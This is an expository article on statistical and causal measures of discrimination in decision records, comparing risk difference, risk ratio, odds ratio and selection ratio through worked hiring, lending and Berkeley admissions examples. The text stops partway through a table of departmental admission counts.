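# Risk Difference, Risk Ratio and Odds Ratio as Measures of Discrimination: Their Limits and the Causal Alternatives

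## What it means to measure discrimination in decisions

Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio are ways of comparing how often two groups receive an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected job application, a refused loan or a denial of bail. Courts, regulators and computer scientists use them to look for discrimination in records of past decisions by people or algorithms. A typical record is an employer's hiring file, with one row per applicant listing the applicant's group (here, ethnic minority or majority), some characteristics such as age and trade certificates, and the outcome.

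Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, describe a decision record as a group, a yes-or-no decision, and the legally relevant features that the decision-maker considered. The analyst normally takes the protected group, the one whose treatment is in question, from civil rights law. Žliobaitė (2015) points out in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that one outcome must also be better than the other. If neither is better, nobody loses anything by receiving one instead of the other.

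### The two-by-two table

Drop everything from the hiring file except group and outcome, and four counts remain. Suppose that 100 minority and 200 majority applicants sought the job:

| | Rejected | Hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (protected group) | a = 60 | b = 40 | n1 = 100 |
| Majority (comparison group) | c = 80 | d = 120 | n2 = 200 |

The notation follows *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012). The rejection rate is p1 = a/n1 = 60/100 = 0.60 for the protected group and p2 = c/n2 = 80/200 = 0.40 for the comparison group. The rates matter more than the counts because the groups differ in size. This employer rejected more majority applicants than minority ones, yet a minority applicant was 1.5 times as likely to be rejected. All three measures need only p1 and p2. The risk difference subtracts one rate from the other,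 the risk ratio divides one by the other, and the odds ratio divides the corresponding odds.

Measuring discrimination also requires deciding whom to include in the table. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) lists several options: the whole population of a state in a dispute over jury selection, the eligible labour force in an employment case, and the actual applicants in a case about loans. The choice can change the result. An employer who advertises only where few minority job-seekers will notice could still reject minority and majority applicants at the same rate, and a table of applicants would omit the minority job-seekers who never saw the advertisement.

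### Disparity and discrimination

The 20-point difference between p1 and p2 is a disparity, or gap, which is a difference between groups in how often they receive a favorable decision, whatever its cause. Discrimination is the part of a disparity that is due to group membership and has no justification.

Romei and Ruggieri define discrimination as an unjustified distinction between people based on their membership of a group, so a justified distinction does not count. A minimum voting age treats people differently because of their age, but the law expressly allows it. A transport company that hires only people with a truck-driving licence will turn away more women than men, since fewer women hold one, but its drivers need the licence to do the job. The same requirement for a desk job might produce an equally large gap without that justification. Calculating a gap of 20 points therefore isn't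 enough by itself to show whether it amounts to discrimination, because what counts as a justification is a legal or moral judgement. Courts generally treat a statistical gap as prima facie evidence, which the employer must answer and can rebut with a good answer.

The law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord refuses a tenant because of race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The standard example is redlining. As Žliobaitė recounts, banks used to deny loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. Race was not a formal criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had a much larger non-white population than average.

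Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, use invented figures to show how an analyst could uncover redlining in a credit file that does not record race. In their example, a lender puts 25% of people in New York City in the "bad credit" class, but 95% of those from neighbourhood 10451, and census data show that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Of every 100 people there, 95 have the bad rating and five do not. Even if all five were black, 75 of the 80 black residents would still have the bad rating, or about 94%, roughly 3.7 times the citywide rate.

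The calculation assumes that the people in the lender's file resemble the residents in the census, which may not be true. It also shows why redlining is easy to miss. The lender may treat black and white neighbours alike, so a comparison within the neighbourhood shows no difference between them. The burden appears only when the neighbourhood is compared with the rest of the city. The lender could still argue that the neighbourhood is a legitimate predictor of unpaid loans, and the dispute would then be about whether using it is justified.

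### Drawing the causes

"Due to group membership" is a claim about causes, and researchers often set out such claims in a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the value of the second may depend on the value of the first. For the hiring file, a small diagram could contain these routes between group and hiring:

- group → hiring
- group → qualification → hiring
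- group ← family migration history → age → hiring

The single arrow from group to hiring is the direct path. It represents an employer reacting to the applicant's ethnicity itself. The path through qualification is indirect, and qualification is a mediator, a variable that group membership influences and that in turn influences the decision. For example, minority children may have gone to poorer schools and left with fewer certificates. Both paths are causal because they lead from group to hiring along forward-pointing arrows.

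Age works differently because group membership does not affect it. Suppose many minority families arrived in the country recently, so the minority is younger on average, and the employer prefers older applicants. Family migration history influences both group and age, so the path from group to hiring through age begins backwards along the arrow from migration history to group. This path is called non-causal or "spurious", and age is a confounder, meaning a variable that is associated with group membership through a common cause and also influences the decision. The path adds to the gap between the groups, but changing someone's group would not affect the decision through it.

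Pearl (2013) already used the core of this diagram in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, with sex, qualification and hiring, to explain the difference between the two causal paths. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that an arrow only allows for a possible dependence, while a missing arrow is a firm assumption that there is none. The arrow group → hiring therefore leaves open whether ethnicity has any direct effect on hiring, whereas omitting it would assume that the employer ignores ethnicity. The diagram above also has no arrow from age to qualification. This assumption is rather doubtful, because older applicants may have had more time to collect certificates, in which case the diagram needs that arrow.

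People can disagree about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, and the data may not settle the question. In *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015) imagine a credit dataset in which women have lower incomes than men and the bank refuses loans to people with low incomes. Two explanations fit the same correlations. Sex might be linked to income only through some accident of how the dataset was assembled, in which case the link between sex and refusal is spurious. Or being a woman might cause the low income, in which case sex is an indirect cause of the refusal, which Bonchi and colleagues want to detect as discrimination.

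Authors also label the same variable differently. Qureshi and colleagues call qualification a confounder in their hiring example, but by the definitions used here it is a mediator wherever group membership affects who becomes qualified. Neighbourhood is even harder to classify. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) models indirect discrimination as the effect of group membership on the decision along causal paths through "redlining attributes". Redlining is indirect discrimination in law either way, but whether it is also an indirect effect in the causal sense depends on whether one thinks group membership affects where people live.

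### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. In the diagram, this deletes every arrow pointing into the variable and leaves the other arrows unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

Comparing minority and majority applicants in the hiring file means comparing people who also differ in age. An intervention on group would cut the arrow from migration history to group, so age would no longer differ between the two settings of group. Qualifications would still differ, because they lie downstream of group. The difference in hiring rates under the intervention would therefore include the direct path and the path through qualifications, but not the one through age.

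Nobody can assign ethnicity or sex to applicants. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) considers the more practical option of hiding an applicant's sex from a hiring committee, or giving the committee a false, fixed or randomised indication of it. This changes what the committee believes but not the applicant's education, so it targets only the direct effect.

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened to a person if something had been different, such as whether the 29-year-old in the first row would have got the job as a member of the majority. Bonchi and colleagues argue that proving discrimination means answering a question of this kind, and they illustrate it with Dr. Seuss's story *The Sneetches*. In the story, creatures with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that the plain-bellied ones lack, and a machine can add or remove a star. With such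 a machine, one could compare how others treat the same Sneetch before and after the change. A hiring file records only one group and one outcome for each applicant, so the outcome the applicant would have had as a member of the other group can never be observed.

The question is also ambiguous, because it leaves open whether the applicant, as a member of the majority, would have gone to a better school and earned the certificate. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads this as keeping qualifications at the value they had before the imagined change of race, which limits the question to the direct path. If qualifications can change too, the answer also includes the indirect path,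 so the same applicant might be a victim under one version of the question but not the other.

Bonchi and colleagues call the usual methods of finding discrimination in data correlation-based. The label fits any measure calculated from group and decision alone, because it reflects only the association between them. Suppose 40 of the 100 minority applicants and 120 of the 200 majority applicants held the certificate. An employer who hired strictly by certificate would produce exactly the table above, but so could an employer who held minority applicants to a higher standard because of their ethnicity. Most of the dispute over these measures and their causal alternatives concerns what a gap between groups can show about how the decisions were made.

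### How the measures reached computer science

The measures are much older than their use on algorithms. According to Romei and Ruggieri, their names come mainly from biostatistics and epidemiology, where researchers compare how often an outcome occurs in two groups. The word "risk" comes from these fields. The selection ratio, which compares rates of favourable decisions, comes from work on employment discrimination.

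In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the difference in recovery rates is a fair estimate of the drug's effect. Qureshi and colleagues treat the protected group as the "treatment" group, but they note that nobody assigned its members at random. The same formulas can be applied to hiring data, but without random assignment they lack the causal meaning they have in a trial.

Computer scientists took up the subject with *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008), which gave the new field its name. Data mining means searching large databases for patterns, in this case rules such as "applicants with these characteristics get a bad credit rating". A lender who used such rules to decide on new applications could discriminate even if race and sex were deleted from the data, because background knowledge could link a harmless-looking rule to a protected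 group. The paper formally defined redlining in terms of such links.

The same techniques could also search old records for discrimination, whoever had made the decisions. Ruggieri and colleagues explain that this needs a computer because a bank may show no gap between men and women overall and still make it extremely difficult for older women to get car loans. A file with many characteristics contains a huge number of such combinations, and a program that searches them all needs a number to rank them by. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) introduced a collection of measures for this, calculated from the two-by-two table, in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*. They based the measures on existing norms and regulations and combined them with tests of statistical significance.

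Later machine learning research uses the same calculations under different names. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists "demographic parity" as the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and "disparate impact" as the ratio of those rates. Causal researchers call the plain difference in outcome rates "total variation". *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from this difference and splits it into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

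## How the three measures are calculated and why they disagree

For the hiring file, where p1 is 0.60 and p2 is 0.40, the three measures and the selection ratio take these values:

| Measure | Formula | Hiring file | Value if there is no difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (RD) | p1 − p2 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Risk ratio (RR) | p1 / p2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0 to infinity |
| Odds ratio (OR) | [p1/(1−p1)] / [p2/(1−p2)] | 2.25 | 1 | 0 to infinity |
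| Selection ratio | (1−p1) / (1−p2) | 0.67 | 1 | 0 to infinity |

A risk difference of 20 percentage points means that for every 100 minority applicants, the employer turned down 20 more than it would have at the majority's rejection rate.

Odds compare rejections with hirings instead of with all applicants. The employer rejected 60 minority applicants and hired 40, so their odds of rejection are 60/40 = 1.5. The majority's odds are 80/120 = 0.67, which makes the odds ratio 2.25. The selection ratio compares hiring rates, and minority applicants were hired at two thirds of the majority's rate. Unlike the other measures, the selection ratio falls as the protected group's disadvantage grows.

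Pedreschi and colleagues show that the odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the selection ratio, here 1.50/0.67. When the protected group is worse off, the selection ratio is below 1, so the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio.

The measures agree on which group is worse off. If every cell of the table contains someone, a risk difference above 0, a risk ratio above 1 and an odds ratio above 1 all imply one another, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes, and they also imply a selection ratio below 1. But the measures can rank the sizes of two gaps differently.

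### Two gaps of five points

Suppose a strict employer accepts 10% of the comparison group and 5% of the protected group, while a lenient employer accepts 90% and 85%.

| | Strict employer | Lenient employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rates (p1, p2) | 95%, 90% | 15%, 10% |
| Risk difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Risk ratio | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 1.59 |
| Selection ratio | 0.50 | 0.94 |

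Both employers' rejection rates are 5 percentage points higher for protected applicants than for the comparison group, so the risk difference is the same. At the strict employer, protected applicants have half the comparison group's chance of a job. The selection ratio reflects this, but the risk ratio is close to 1 because a 95% rejection rate is only slightly higher than a 90% one. At the lenient employer, protected applicants have nearly the same chance of a job as the comparison group but 1.5 times the risk of rejection. The risk ratio therefore ranks the lenient employer as worse, while the selection ratio and the odds ratio rank the strict one as worse.

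The measures disagree partly because the possible values of the risk difference and risk ratio depend on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is. Since p1 cannot exceed 1, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1/p2. At the strict employer, the risk ratio could be at most 1.11 and the risk difference at most 0.10, and they would reach these limits only if the employer rejected every protected applicant.

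The analyst also has to choose whether to count rejections or acceptances. Counting acceptances changes the risk difference from 0.05 to −0.05, and the strict employer's odds ratio from 2.11 to 1/2.11 = 0.47. The risk ratio changes from 1.06 to 0.50, which cannot be calculated from 1.06 without knowing the rates. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, discuss the same issue in medicine, where a researcher can count either the living or the dead. They note that people usually regard this dependence on the choice as a drawback of the risk ratio compared with the odds ratio.

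The four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978, compares selection rates rather than rejection rates. According to *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020), a selection ratio below 0.80 can serve as prima facie evidence of adverse impact under the rule. The strict employer's ratio of 0.50 falls below this threshold, while the lenient employer's ratio of 0.94 is above it. A four-fifths rule for rejections would flag the lenient employer instead. The comparison group's rejection rate is 10/15 = 0.67 of the protected group's at the lenient employer and 90/95 = 0.95 at the strict one.

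The gap the rule allows also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer who accepts 90% of the comparison group can accept as few as 72% of the protected group and still meet the threshold, a gap of 18 percentage points. If the employer accepts only 10% of the comparison group, the minimum is 8%, a gap of two points.

### Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio

People often read an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio. This does little harm when the outcome is rare. If an employer rejects hardly anyone, both acceptance rates are close to 1, so the selection ratio is too, and dividing the risk ratio by it changes little. At the lenient employer, the odds ratio of 1.59 is still fairly close to the risk ratio of 1.50. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* suggests that the approximation is good for outcomes that occur in less than about 10% of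 cases. It also gives an example where the approximation fails. If 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo, the odds ratio for survival is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

In 1999 this mistake distorted news about racial and sex bias in medicine. A study from Georgetown University Medical Center asked physicians whether they would refer patients with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a heart examination. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), an article for clinicians, reported that black women received "just 40% of the referrals of white men". According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, critics writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* restated the results as the number of patients referred out of ten in each group, which was nine for white men, black men and white women, and eight for black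 women.

With these rounded figures, the odds of referral are 8/2 = 4 for black women and 9/1 = 9 for white men. The odds ratio is 0.44, close to the 40% in the article, but the ratio of the referral rates is 0.89. The researchers conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The critics had a good point, but their ratio makes the gap look small partly because it counts referrals. Physicians failed to refer two out of ten black women and one out of ten white men, so the risk ratio for non-referral is 2.

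The odds ratio remains popular with good reason. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly. It can also stay the same when a file contains too few records of one outcome. Suppose the employer kept the records of everyone it rejected but lost a random half of those for the people it hired. The file would then show 60 rejected and 20 hired minority applicants, and 80 rejected and 60 hired majority applicants. The odds ratio would still be 2.25, but the risk ratio would drop from 1.50 to 1.31 and the risk difference from 0.20 to 0.18.

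### What the choice does to an investigation

These disagreements matter most when someone uses a measure to decide where to look for discrimination first. Pedreschi and colleagues tested this on the German credit dataset of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit decisions. A program searched for subsets of customers in which a protected group did worse, and listed the top 1,000 subsets by each measure.

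The lists for the risk ratio and the odds ratio overlapped a lot, as did those for the risk difference and the selection ratio. The lists for the risk ratio and the selection ratio overlapped least. An investigator checking the top 1,000 cases by selection ratio would have missed one with a risk ratio of 7.8. Pedreschi and colleagues link this disagreement to a difference between European and American law, although *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) points out that they are inconsistent about which measures belong to which legal system.

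Some measures compare the protected group with the average for everyone instead of with the comparison group. In the hiring file, the employer rejected 140 of the 300 applicants, or 47%, so the ratio falls from 1.50 to 0.60/0.47 = 1.29. The average includes the protected group, so the ratio moves towards 1 as that group's share of the applicants grows. In the German data, the case with the highest risk ratio, 9.5, was not among the top 1,000 when the program ranked cases by their ratio to the average.

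### Why odds ratios do not average

Suppose an employer has two departments, and each group sends half of its applicants to each.

| | Comparison group accepted | Protected group accepted | RD | RR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Department 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Both together | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The risk differences of 0.15 and 0.25 average to the overall 0.20, but the odds ratio is 3 in each department and 2.33 in the two together. This drop comes from the arithmetic of odds, not from one group applying more often to the tougher department, since both groups split evenly between the two.

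Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Under the definition that Colnet and colleagues use, a measure is collapsible if its overall value is always a weighted average of the subgroup values, with positive weights that add to 1. For the risk difference, each weight is the subgroup's share of the population. For the risk ratio, each weight is the department's share of the comparison group's rejections. Department 1 has 10 such rejections for every 50 in department 2, so the overall risk ratio is 1/6 × 2.50 + 5/6 × 1.50 = 1.67. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) show in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* that no general weights of this kind exist for the odds ratio.

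The reason is easier to see on a graph with the comparison group's rejection rate on one axis and the protected group's on the other, so that each department is a point. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) shows that points with the same risk difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same risk ratio, but points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve. Combining the departments averages their rejection rates, so the combined point is halfway along the straight line between the departments' points, which puts it off the curve. The comparison group's overall rejection rate is 30%, so the protected group's would have to be about 56% for an odds ratio of 3, but it is only 50%.

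The distortion is large only when the odds ratio within the subgroups is far from 1 and the rates differ greatly between subgroups, according to *Rothman diagrams*. An example in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) meets both conditions. The odds ratio is 9 in each of two sets of patients, but 5.4 when the sets are combined.

This can mislead anyone who compares odds ratios before and after adding explanatory variables to a logistic regression. Adding department to the model in the example raises the odds ratio for group from 2.33 to 3, but the risk difference stays at 0.20. From the odds ratios alone, an analyst might conclude that applicants' choice of department had been hiding some of the discrimination.

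Which department in the example treats protected applicants worse also depends on the measure. It is department 1 by the risk ratio and department 2 by the risk difference, while the odds ratio is the same for both. Colnet and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a blood pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its previous level in both lower-risk and higher-risk patients. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the lower-risk group and by 8 percentage points in the higher-risk group. Anyone claiming that an effect is "the same" in two groups therefore needs to name the measure.

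### The normalised difference

The largest possible gap depends on how many applicants the employer accepts, so a five-point gap may be close to the maximum or far below it. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) proposes dividing the gap by its maximum.

To find the maximum, imagine a queue in which every comparison applicant stands ahead of every protected applicant, and the employer accepts people from the front until the places run out. Žliobaitė compares this to a supposedly fictional account of the *Titanic*, in which all first-class passengers had priority over third class. Let π be the share of all applicants whom the employer accepts, and α the comparison group's share of the applicants. The largest possible gap is then:

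d_max = min( π/α , (1−π)/(1−α) )

The first term applies when the places run out before the comparison group does. No protected applicant gets in, and the comparison group's acceptance rate is π/α. The second term applies when there are places left after the whole comparison group has got in. All the rejections then fall on the protected group, whose rejection rate is (1−π)/(1−α). The normalised difference is:

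δ = (p1 − p2) / d_max

In the hiring file, π is 160/300 and α is 200/300, so d_max is 0.80 and the normalised difference is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If the groups are equally large, the five-point gap gives a normalised difference of 0.33 at the strict employer and 0.20 at the lenient one.

Žliobaitė tried the normalised difference on Adult, a benchmark dataset of census records in which the favourable outcome is a high income. Men had high incomes more often than women by 19.9 percentage points, which was 54.4% of the maximum possible gap. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple prediction model) trained without sex as an input nearly halved the gap, to 10.9 points. But it also predicted high incomes for only 14.4% of people, compared with 24.7% in the data, which made the maximum possible gap smaller. The normalised difference fell only to 51.3%, so a developer who looked only at the risk difference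 would have overestimated the improvement.

### Žliobaitė's simulation

In the survey of discrimination measures, Žliobaitė then compared the normalised difference with other measures on artificial data, where the true level of discrimination was known. The procedure for planting a level d was:

1. Give 10,000 people random scores between 0 and 1, and assign them to the two groups at random.
2. Pick a random share d of these people and sort them by score.
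3. Reassign the group labels among them so that the comparison group gets the highest scores and the protected group the lowest.
4. Accept the highest scorers in the whole population until the acceptance rate reaches the chosen level.

With d = 50%, half of the population is perfectly sorted by group and the other half is a random mix. Žliobaitė varied d, the acceptance rate, and the size of the protected group, and averaged the results of 100 runs for each setting.

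The normalised difference recovered the planted level in all of them. The risk difference followed the trend but shrank when the groups and outcomes were very unbalanced. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% accepted, it stayed near zero even when the planted discrimination was close to 100%, because the largest gap possible in that setting (d_max) is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11.

The ratios had the opposite problem and could indicate severe discrimination where Žliobaitė had planted very little. When 90% of people are in the protected group, 10% of all people are accepted and 10% discrimination is planted, the procedure accepts on average 19% of the comparison group and 9% of the protected group. The selection ratio is then 0.47 and the odds ratio 2.4. Žliobaitė also objected that ratios are asymmetric, because discrimination in one direction gives values between 0 and 1, while discrimination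 in the other gives values from 1 to infinity. Taking logarithms removes the asymmetry but not the sensitivity to imbalance. The survey recommends the normalised difference in general and the plain risk difference for fairly balanced data, and advises against ratios.

This ranking depends heavily on how Žliobaitė defined planted discrimination. In the sorted share d of the population, the expected gap is d_max, and in the rest it is zero. The expected risk difference is therefore d × d_max. The normalised difference divides this by d_max, which gives back d, so it was certain to rank first under this definition.

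A different definition of discrimination would favour a different measure. Suppose discrimination means that an employer turns away one in five of the protected applicants it would otherwise have accepted. The selection ratio is then 0.80 at every acceptance rate. With two equally large groups, the normalised difference is 0.11 if the employer accepts 10% of the comparison group and 0.47 if it accepts 90%, even though the employer behaves the same way in both cases. So the simulation is good evidence that the measures react differently to unbalanced data, but it can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on what kind of unfair treatment the analyst wants to measure.

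It also isn't obvious that the extreme setting, where 90% of applicants are protected and 90% of applicants are accepted, should score near 100%. All the rejected applicants are protected, so the rejections are as one-sided as possible. But about 89% of protected applicants are still accepted, and the selection ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths test.

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed all 553,270,671 ways in which a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions could be distributed over 56 people in two groups. They then checked how the values of six fairness measures shifted as the data became less balanced. The difference in acceptance rates shifted, but it was one of the two most stable measures.

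This does not contradict Žliobaitė's result. Brzezinski and colleagues varied how many people truly belonged to the positive class, not how many the classifier accepted, and they did not add discrimination to the data for the measures to detect. They also expressed all six measures as differences, partly on Žliobaitė's advice, so their results can't be used to compare differences with ratios.

### Small files and chance

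None of these measures accounts for the number of applicants. If the hiring file were a tenth of its size, with 6 of 10 minority and 8 of 20 majority applicants rejected, every value would stay the same. But in the smaller file, rejecting just one fewer minority applicant would raise the selection ratio from 0.67 to 0.83, enough to meet the four-fifths threshold. If no majority applicants were rejected, calculating the risk ratio and odds ratio would require dividing by zero.

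A significance test estimates how likely a gap at least this large would be if only chance separated the groups. One version in Žliobaitė's survey divides the risk difference by its standard error, which is a measure of its random variation:

z = (p1 − p2) / √[ p1(1−p1)/n1 + p2(1−p2)/n2 ]

By convention, a result above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant. The full hiring file gives 0.20/0.06 = 3.3, and the small one gives 0.20/0.19, or about 1.1. Fisher's exact test suits small files better because it works directly from the counts, without an approximation that needs large numbers. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies it to a table of employers' callbacks by applicants' perceived race.

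A non-significant result does not prove that the employer treated the groups alike, because the file may be too small to reveal a difference. In a very large file, even a small gap can be significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, for example, rejection rates of 40.5% and 40.0% give a z of 2.3, which is significant although the gap is only half a percentage point. d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019), in *Conscientious Classification*, warn that even minute levels of discrimination can be statistically significant while remaining within what society or the law tolerates.

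## Why a gap between groups is not yet discrimination

Two employers can arrive at the same two-by-two table in completely different ways. Suppose each of them receives applications from 300 women and 300 men and decides as follows:

| | Rejected | Hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (protected group) | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Men (comparison group) | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The rejection rates are 60% and 40%, as in the hiring file, so the risk difference is again 0.20, the risk ratio 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25.

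At the first workplace, all 600 applicants are equally qualified, but the interviewer takes points off every woman's score because she is a woman. Without the deduction, 180 women would have passed, the same number as men.

At the second workplace, the employer ignores sex and hires 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of the rest. However, 200 of the men are qualified and only 100 of the women:

| | Qualified applicants hired | Other applicants hired | All applicants hired |
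|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 120 of 300 |
| Men | 160 of 200 | 20 of 100 | 180 of 300 |

At the second employer, a woman has the same chance of a job as a man with the same qualification. Only the first employer discriminates directly, but the second may still be discriminating indirectly by asking for the qualification if the job doesn't require it.

No measure calculated from the first table can distinguish the two employers, because they have the same four counts and any formula will give the same result for both. This includes the normalised difference and significance tests. More applications would not help either, since they can only help rule out chance as the source of the gap.

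### Different causes, identical files

Adding a column for qualification can help distinguish the two workplaces. Among qualified applicants, the gap between men and women disappears at the second workplace but stays at 20 points at the first. This comparison works only if the column records qualification accurately. A third employer might have equally able male and female applicants, but interviewers who underrate women and mark 200 men and only 100 women as "qualified". If this employer then hires 80% of those marked qualified and 20% of the rest, its file will look exactly like the second employer's.

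Statisticians summarise the contents of such a file by its joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of values. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, constructed two scenarios with different causal structures and the same joint distribution. In lending terms, they look like this:

- **Profiling:** Repayment differs between the groups. The lender looks at a measure of financial activity, which tracks repayment, and adds a bonus or penalty for the applicant's group.
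- **Wealth:** One group is wealthier than the other, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The lender scores applicants by wealth alone.

The first score uses group membership, while the second does not seem directly discriminatory. To make the two scores match, Hardt and colleagues code the groups as +1 and −1, repayment as +1, and default as −1. In the profiling scenario, 88% of the +1 group and 12% of the −1 group repay. Financial activity equals the repayment value plus random noise, and the score is financial activity plus the group value. In the +1 group, scores therefore centre on 2 for people who repay and on 0 for those who default.

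In the wealth scenario, the +1 group has a wealth distribution of that shape, with 88% centred on 2 and 12% on 0. The −1 group matches in the same way. The odds of repaying at a score of r are e^(2r) for both groups in both scenarios. Group, repayment and score therefore have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios, so any test that uses only these three variables must give the same result for both lenders.

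An analyst who can see the inputs to the scores still can't tell from the data alone which scenario produced them. Wealth in one scenario has the same distribution as the sum of group and financial activity in the other, so a single file could contain all of these columns and fit both causal structures. The analyst has to know what the columns mean and what causes what. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their fairness test, which compares scores among people with the same actual outcome, can point to concerns that need scrutiny but can't prove that a score is fair or unfair.

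*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turns the example into a general theorem. A variable is "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way that one accepts as non-discriminatory, as some people would say of qualification. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a causal path runs to it from group membership without passing through a resolving variable. The theorem states that no criterion calculated from the joint distribution can determine in general whether an optimal prediction shows unresolved discrimination, even after someone has decided which variables are resolving.

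Data can sometimes settle the question under certain assumptions. One is faithfulness, the assumption that any independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal diagram and not a coincidence of the numbers. The two scenarios match only because they violate it. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such violations arise naturally when someone designs a predictor. In the profiling scenario, the best possible score already contains all the information about repayment that group membership could provide. Group and repayment are therefore independent among people with the same score, even though the diagram has an arrow between them.

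This makes the theorem most relevant to algorithms trained to predict as well as possible. In files of human decisions, the third employer's case is probably more common, because the files don't include what the interviewers really knew and thought.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study in the fall of 1973. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) defined "bias" as a statistical association between sex and admission, and "discrimination" as decisions influenced by an applicant's sex when sex had no bearing on qualifications. They set out to look for bias and then to determine whether it resulted from discrimination.

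Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, it would have admitted 277 more women, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance. The selection ratio was 0.78, which would have failed the later four-fifths rule.

Many accounts of the case, including that of Bonchi and colleagues, say that the university was sued over these figures. Despite its title, the blog post *In 1973, UC Berkeley was sued for gender bias* (2022) concludes that the lawsuit is a legend. It quotes Bickel's recollection that an associate dean only feared a lawsuit.

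Departments made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues examined them individually to find which were responsible for the gap. Sixteen of the 101 departments had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of only 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. Even the department with the worst result for women was not a clear case of discrimination. A gap at least that extreme would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000 in a single department, but the chance of finding at least one among 85 departments is almost 6%.

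Bickel and colleagues explained the shortfall of admitted women by looking at which departments women and men had applied to. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. The article compares the applicants to fish of equal size swimming towards a net. If the females all try the fine mesh and the males all try the coarse mesh, only males get through, even though neither mesh separates fish by sex.

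The pattern is easy to see in the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reprints the counts from the standard dataset. The last column is the women's rejection rate minus the men's, so a negative value means that women did better:

| Department | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
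| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) | −0.20 |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) | −0.05 |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) | 0.03 |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) | −0.02 |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) | 0.04 |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) | −0.01 |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) | 0.14 |

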